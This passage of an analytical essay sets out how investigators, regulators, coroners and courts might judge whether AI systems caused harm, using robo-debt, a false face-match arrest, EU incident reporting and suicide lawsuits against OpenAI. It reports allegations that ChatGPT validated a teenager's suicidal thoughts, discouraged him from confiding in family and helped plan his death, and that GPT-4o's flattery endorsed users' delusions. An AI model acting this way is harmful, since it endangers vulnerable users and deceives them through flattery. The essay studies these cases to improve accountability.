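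Whether a chatbot's answer is more like Suzy's rock or the railway switch therefore depends on what people normally do after a refusal. The third row is a reasonable comparison if many give up, but not if this person would certainly have searched. The formal definition clarifies the disagreement, but the assessor still needs evidence about the person.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* also argues that preemption requires proof that the backup cause did not act. In an AI case, a browser history could provide that proof. If it shows that the person had already read the same facts on a website, the website and the AI system may each have been sufficient to cause the harm. Halpern compares such cases to a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have burned the forest down. Under his definition, the lightning and the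 match together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

The best fix is to record two findings: whether the system supplied what the person used, and whether the harm would have been avoided, delayed or milder without the system. To assess the second, researchers could give volunteers the same task with only a search engine and measure how long they take and how much they find. Hoffmann recommends a similar comparison with existing methods when developers test a model for misuse. If a chatbot reduced a week of searching to a few minutes, it may have made the harm happen sooner, even though every fact was public.

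### What the system failed to say

The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* also alleges that ChatGPT failed, among other things, to refuse, interrupt, flag or report the conversations. Omissions are difficult for any causal method because there are so many of them. For example, Ikner's phone also did not alert the police. An assessor therefore has to decide what the system should have done before asking what would have happened if it had done so.

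The counterfactual depends on the standard applied to the system. If ChatGPT had refused, the gunman could still have used a search engine. A report would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had read it, passed it on and persuaded the police to act in time. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to warn anyone. The duty to warn is a legal question, but whether the attack could have been foreseen also matters to an assessor, because a standard is unfair if it depends on information the system did not have.

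Once the outcome is known, warning signs look clearer than they were. Reason points out that someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one at FSU. Hoffmann describes a related trade-off, in which guardrails that stop a model from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing some ordinary ones.

To reduce hindsight bias, the assessor could mix the conversation with similar ones from users who harmed nobody, and ask reviewers who do not know the outcomes what the system should have done at each point. If the reviewers agree on a response, the assessor can substitute it for the system's actual response and grade the links from that point on. If they disagree, the assessor should conclude that no standard exists yet.

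The omission may also be the company's. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) covers a lawsuit over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". ChatGPT's replies and the company's alleged failure to report need separate verdicts, because the replies might have contributed nothing to the deaths even if a report would have prevented them.

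### Harm that shows only in aggregate

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups. It rejects 700 from the first group and 730 from the second, and the whole difference is due to a slight bias in the tool. If the bias helped nobody in the second group, 30 of them lost an interview because of it. For any one of the 730, the probability that the bias caused the rejection is 30/730, or about 4%. An assessor would answer "unlikely" in all 730 cases and be wrong in 30 of them.

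Even the overall effect is hard to detect. An auditor would need about 3,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, and one employer may never have that many.

Hoffmann discusses COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores for more than 18,000 people and found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann concludes that it probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. In one case, a judge admitted that a score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence. His admission connects the score to one person's sentence, but it does not show that racial bias had raised the score.

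Some harms are even more diffuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could measure their losses, but no reader could say which article they would otherwise have read. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' financial filings and found that the filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems. They argue that harms to social systems fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account.

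The solution is to give a verdict on the group. "The tool's bias denied about 30 of these 730 people an interview, and nobody can tell which 30" is precise and more useful than 730 verdicts of "unlikely". Running the applications through a corrected tool would suggest who some of the 30 might be, but two equally fair corrections might pick different people.

### A product that keeps changing

Earlier cases help drug assessors because the drug stays the same. Developers change AI systems, and even they may not know what a change has done. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery after an April 2025 update to several changes that had each "looked beneficial individually" but may have done harm in combination. An investigator who tested each change separately on the older version might have found nothing wrong.

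A system can also change while the model stays the same. In September 2024, Anthropic added an instruction on answering questions about recent news to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt. Anyone comparing cases from August and October by model name would have missed this change.

Assessors could instead group earlier cases by what the system did, such as endorsing a delusion over many hours, and replay recorded conversations from those cases on each new version. If the new version behaves the same way, the earlier cases are relevant to it, much as a reaction to one antibiotic is a warning about its close chemical relatives. The match will be imperfect, because a new voice or a longer memory could change how people respond to the same words. A lack of earlier cases means little when a version has been in use for only three weeks.

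### Automated decisions that can be rerun

When a system decides something about a person, such as whether they owe money, the person usually doesn't reply to it and the inputs are on file. An investigator can therefore change one input and recalculate the decision. This comes closer to the counterfactual than any test of a drug's effect on a patient, because a patient who improves in the days after stopping a drug may have been recovering anyway.

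Deanna Amato's case shows how well this can work. She had received Australian social security payments while studying. Years later, the government's "robo-debt" scheme, which used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, calculated that she owed A$2,754. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the benefits agency, Centrelink, spread her income for the 2011–12 tax year evenly over the fortnights. The average did not match what she had reported for April to June 2012, so Centrelink concluded that she had under-reported her earnings.

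In an invented example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 20 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the last six, correctly reporting no income. The yearly total of A$40,000 averages about A$1,538 over 26 fortnights, so the rule wrongly counts that amount as undeclared income in each of the six fortnights when the person earned nothing.

After Amato sued, Centrelink obtained her actual earnings from her former employer and bank and recalculated the debt. The true overpayment was A$1.48. Only the income figures changed in the recalculation, so the averaging and the penalty that depended on it account for practically all of the original debt.

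Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87 to pay the debt. With a correct calculation, it could have taken at most A$1.48, so the error cost her at least A$1,708.39 until she got the money back. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government also had to pay her A$92.06 in interest. On the adapted scale, all three links are certain for the lost money.

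Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address, and Amato did not answer them. If she had received them and sent in her payslips, the debt might never have arisen. The missed letters are therefore a partner cause, but they do not weaken the verdict, because without the averaging Centrelink would have had almost no reason to write to her. Recalculating the debt cannot measure distress, though. She told Victoria Legal Aid (2019) that she was glad not to have a big debt "looming over me anymore", and an assessor would have to judge any effect on her health in the usual way.

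A rerun also requires someone to supply the correct inputs. Centrelink had the power to get Amato's records all along, but people who challenged a robo-debt were often told to provide payslips or bank statements first, according to Victoria Legal Aid. If the code is wrong instead of the data, the investigator corrects the code and reruns it on the same inputs. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home-care hours for disabled people and mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors led to incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the program and came to light only through a lawsuit.

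Reruns are less conclusive when another person acts on the result. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face match. Michigan State Police had searched for a shoplifter using a blurry still from a security camera, and the search returned Williams's expired driving licence photo. His newer photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match. This is almost a rerun, because the same still was compared with two photos of the same man. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the software would have shown results from two companies' algorithms, with confidence scores. An investigator with the original still, photo database and software could repeat the search and see how close the match was.

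That would settle what the system did, but an assessor also needs the police file to judge what the detectives would have done without it. According to the complaint, the investigation had made no progress for five months before the search. Afterwards, the only other evidence against Williams came from a security contractor who had not been in the shop, had watched the same poor footage, and already knew about the match. If that is accurate, police would almost certainly not have arrested him without the match, even though the printed result carried a notice that it was not grounds for an arrest.

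## What incident databases, regulators, coroners and courts require

Robert Williams's arrest led to a lawsuit and an entry in the AI Incident Database. An annotator classifying the entry and a court hearing the lawsuit both have to decide whether the face match led to the arrest. The court should demand more evidence than the annotator, because an editor can correct a database entry far more easily than an appeal court can undo a judgment.

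How sure a body needs to be depends on the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the system contributed, *F* the cost of wrongly finding that it did, and *M* the cost of missing a real contribution. The expected cost of a positive finding is (1 − *p*)*F*, and that of a negative finding is *pM*. The positive finding is the better choice when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

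If missing a real contribution is nine times as bad as a false finding, a probability of just over 10% is enough to find that the AI system contributed. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a false finding is 19 times as bad, it is 95%. Databases, regulators, coroners and courts describe their thresholds in words. Matching those words to causality categories is approximate, since nobody has measured how often a verdict of "probable" is right in AI cases.

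### Incident databases

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI harm as harm, or potential harm, that is "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system". Its annotators apply this definition to cases in the AI Incident Database by answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. They answer "yes" if the technology was involved, its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and the harm "may not have occurred ...". They answer "maybe" if the link is unclear.

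The word "may" makes the last condition easy to meet. Almost any harm that follows a chatbot's answer might not have happened if the chatbot had refused to answer. "Clearly" is stricter, so the most sensible reading is that a "probable" case should get a "yes" and a "possible" case a "maybe". Ms. A's first episode would then be a "maybe". The definition doesn't explain "directly", and annotators could disagree about a chatbot that harmed someone only by keeping them awake.

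Annotators also record whether tangible harm occurred, without considering whether AI was involved. This keeps the event separate from its suspected cause, as drug-safety staff do when they distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. The OECD's note on Luca Walker came from a system that doesn't make this separation or allow the answer "maybe".

Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their answers. This should catch careless mistakes, but it can't supply facts missing from the news reports. If no article mentions that a man had stopped taking his medication, both annotators may wrongly answer "yes".

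A database should accept cases in which an AI system possibly contributed to harm, as long as it labels them "possible". Some of these cases will turn out to be wrong, which inflates the count of AI harms and may embarrass a company, but readers can report errors and editors can fix them. Rejecting a real case may hide a new kind of harm, and CSET lists earlier detection of emerging harms among the purposes of this work.

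### Regulators

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

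The causal threshold for reporting depends on the harm. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days of learning of the incident. For other harm to health, it must report once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

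The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts an incident as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. "In its concrete form" presumably covers harm that the system hastened or worsened, because an illness in March is a different concrete harm from one in October. Indirect causes also count, such as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment.

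For a death, a verdict of "possible" would be enough, because a provider who thinks the system explains the death about as well as anything else must at least suspect the system. For other harm, "probable" clearly meets the threshold, and "possible" might also meet it, because a "reasonable likelihood" could be less than 50%.

These deadlines are far too short for a full assessment. The Danish student's psychiatrist, for example, read the chat log more than six months after the student left hospital. A provider may therefore send an incomplete report first and complete it later. In drug-safety terms, the first report will often rest on a "conditional" verdict.

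Some of the draft's limits concern responsibility more than causation. The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or users' unexpected errors, but includes misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the man who ate bromide had asked ChatGPT only about cleaning, such a rule might not require ChatGPT's provider to report the poisoning, even if the answer had contributed to it.

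The draft covers interference with fundamental rights only when it is significant and on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The case of the hiring tool that wrongly rejected about 30 of 730 people therefore depends on the verdict on the group rather than on individual applicants.

Severity is a separate requirement from causation. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, discusses OpenAI agents that used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Nobody disputes that the agents wrote the posts, but Hennis argues that the damage was too slight to count as a serious incident.

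Unnecessary reporting takes up staff time, and the European Commission warns of a flow of information that requires no action, but a missed report can delay a warning about a system that is still harming people. To protect evidence, the law also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates and changes to log files, either of which could ruin a replay test.

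#### When the duty applies

The European Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law had required guidance by 2 August 2025. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version.

The reporting duty in Article 73 is formally in force from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but in practice it has no high-risk systems to apply to yet. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a July 2026 amendment postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and regulate them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*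 (2026) adds that systems for uses such as recruitment that are already on the market by the new date will face the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

Chatbots are more likely to come under a separate duty, already in force, that requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The draft guidance doesn't cover these reports, but the Commission has published a template for them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, cites the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers therefore risk less by raising a false alarm and have less reason to wait for a "probable" verdict before reporting.

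### Coroners

Coroners in England and Wales decide on the balance of probabilities, accepting a fact if it is more likely than not. In the 2020 Maughan case, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that this standard also applies to suicide. The contribution to the death must also be more than minimal, as in the inquest into Frankie Thomas's death. This test corresponds to "probable" on the adapted scale.

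In *Leo Barber*, assistant coroner Gritt (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to an online forum. Leo, who was 16 and under the care of crisis mental health services, had probably joined the forum because he was already thinking about suicide. Gritt saw no post that directly encouraged him to die, but thought an extremely vulnerable person might find "collective approval" there. He concluded that exposure to the site had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so "contributed to causing his death".

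Leo's earlier suicidal thoughts did not prevent this finding. The coroner did not have to choose between the illness and the forum, because they could be partner causes. But reinforcing a decision contributes to a death only if the person would otherwise have lived longer. Gritt's published reasoning moves from reinforcement to contribution without discussing whether Leo would have. An assessor using the adapted scale would have to address that question when grading the influence link, and might rate it no higher than "possible" if Leo's decision already seemed firm.

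The records were also incomplete. Leo had read other material on the site, but nobody knew what it was. Police could examine his online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt had tried to get evidence from Google through Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and received nothing. As he understood it, Google's position was that its American company held the data and US law prohibited it from complying. A coroner seeking a chat log from OpenAI, another American company, could have the same trouble.

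A coroner's finding does not decide civil or criminal liability, so wrongly finding that an AI system contributed to a death harms the company less than a lost lawsuit would. It can still damage the company's reputation and leave the family with a false explanation. If the coroner misses a real contribution, the family is left without an answer and the product may go unexamined.

Coroners can guard against that last danger without finding causation. They must write a report to prevent future deaths when the evidence makes them concerned that such deaths could occur. One of Gritt's concerns was the difficulty of getting online records, though that difficulty played no part in causing Leo's death. The coroner in Luca Walker's case could likewise voice concern about chatbots whether or not he thought ChatGPT had contributed to the death.

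### American courts

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. This 50% threshold gives equal weight to the mistake of making a company pay for harm it did not cause and the mistake of leaving someone it did harm without compensation.

California's standard jury instruction on causation, CACI 430, requires the defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. Its optional last sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges can omit that sentence when two independent causes were each sufficient, as in Halpern's forest fire example, so California courts can find causation in some cases where the harm would have occurred anyway.

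In court, the relevant comparison is often narrower than the one on the adapted scale. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that the defect caused the harm, so the comparison is with a properly designed chatbot. Ms. A's output link is "certain" compared with no chatbot, but it could be much weaker compared with a less flattering version of GPT-4o.

#### Intervening acts

A defendant can also argue that a later act broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act in many negligence cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that suicide broke the chain if the person could still understand and control the act, but not if the defendant's negligence had driven them to an uncontrollable impulse.

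Drug-safety scales have no equivalent of this rule, and on the adapted scale a deliberate decision does not rule out a contribution. A court may also need evidence of the person's state of mind at the end, and a chat log alone is poor evidence of that.

#### Doubled risk

Some courts use a relative risk of 2 as a test of individual causation, because the excess fraction exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995. Families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The court also accepted that a study showing a smaller increase could be combined with other evidence about the individual.

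The odds formula shows how much other evidence that would take. If there is no confounding and the exposure neither protects anyone nor hastens any case, the prior odds are RR − 1:

| Relative risk | Prior odds | Individual evidence must multiply the odds by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

A strict rule of doubled risk would defeat every claim in the first two rows, even if a log and medical records made it very likely that the AI system contributed. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of relative risk, which nobody has for chatbots and psychosis or suicide. Plaintiffs in the ChatGPT lawsuits therefore have to rely mainly on the conversations and other details of their own cases.

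#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. The parents describe his death as a predictable result of how OpenAI designed the product.

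In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company argues that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he was taking a medication that could make them worse. It also argues that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

These arguments concern different links. His earlier suicidal thoughts and the medication could be alternative causes, but they could equally be partner causes. He had had suicidal thoughts for years, so they do little by themselves to explain why he died that April. The medication would be a stronger candidate for an alternative cause if he had started it or changed the dose shortly before he died.

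ChatGPT's advice to seek help is evidence in OpenAI's favour, but 100 good replies do not show that the others were harmless. The argument about safeguards mostly concerns fault, because a reply can contribute to a death even if the user had to trick the system into giving it.

The parents' strongest evidence is also about outputs, because the log records what ChatGPT wrote. The influence link is harder to prove, since they need to show that Adam would probably have lived, or lived longer, if a properly designed chatbot had answered him. Messages in which he hesitated, and what he did after particular replies, would be more useful for this than the number of alarming messages.

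#### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Similar lawsuits in California are grouped in a coordination proceeding, JCCP 5431, which puts cases with common questions before one judge. The judge can deal with shared evidence and arguments together, but each plaintiff still has to prove individual causation.

Plaintiffs continued to file new claims in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. No jury appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused the harm in any of these cases.

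Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a recent claim by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness does not defeat the claim, because California law allows damages for worsening an existing condition, but the damages cover only the worsening. A jury therefore has to decide how ill he would have been without ChatGPT, whereas an assessor can simply record "started or worsened".

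A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). To assess the harm link, doctors can estimate whether earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it milder, much as they do when a patient sues over a late diagnosis. The influence link depends on whether he would have seen a doctor in time without ChatGPT's advice.

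#### The social media trials

Trials over social media are further along than the ChatGPT cases. A California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Juries can evidently find that a digital product used over many years harmed a particular person, despite the other influences on a child's mental health. The verdict is not scientific evidence that social media causes such harm in general, and it doesn't bind juries in the ChatGPT cases.

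Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a September 2026 dispute, before the next round of trials, over how much jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A drug-safety assessor would want to know about violence at home, which could explain depression or anxiety without any social media. It could also have led a teenager to spend more time online, or made the platforms more harmful to that teenager.

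California judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge could exclude evidence of the violence on this ground, because jurors might simply blame the parents. The jury would then consider fewer alternative causes than an assessor would. If the judge admits the evidence, jurors may assume that the more the violence contributed to the harm, the less social media did, although both may have been necessary.

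### Why one grade cannot serve every purpose

The case of the man who ate bromide is "possible" on the adapted scale, and recovering his conversation with ChatGPT might raise it to "probable". The table shows what each body would probably have done if he had died, assuming that the EU's rule for high-risk systems covered ChatGPT and that his use was foreseeable.

| Body | "Possible", without the conversation | "Probable", with the conversation |
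|---|---|---|
| CSET annotator | Answers "maybe" | Answers "yes" |
| Provider under Article 73 | Reports the death on suspicion | Completes the report |
| English coroner | Makes no finding that ChatGPT contributed | Finds that it contributed |
| California civil jury | Rejects the claim | May find causation, if a properly designed chatbot would have spared him |

The provider's report and the coroner's silence in the middle column are consistent, because the provider has to warn the authorities early and the coroner has to decide what probably happened. Warnings would come too late if the provider waited for "probable", while a coroner who accepted "possible" would name products that may have had nothing to do with the death. Even "probable" would be too weak in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt.

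Changing the threshold is not enough to convert one body's answer into another's, because the bodies also make different comparisons. If ChatGPT gave the man a correct answer about cleaning, it might have contributed to his death without being defective. A coroner could record the contribution, but a claim based on a defective design should fail.

An assessor should therefore pass on the grade for each link, the evidence grade, the exact harm and the comparison behind the verdict. A lawyer could then see that a "certain" grade for the output link is based on comparing ChatGPT with no chatbot, and ask for a replay against a safer version. Anyone who quotes a provider's report should also state that the provider had to file it on suspicion.
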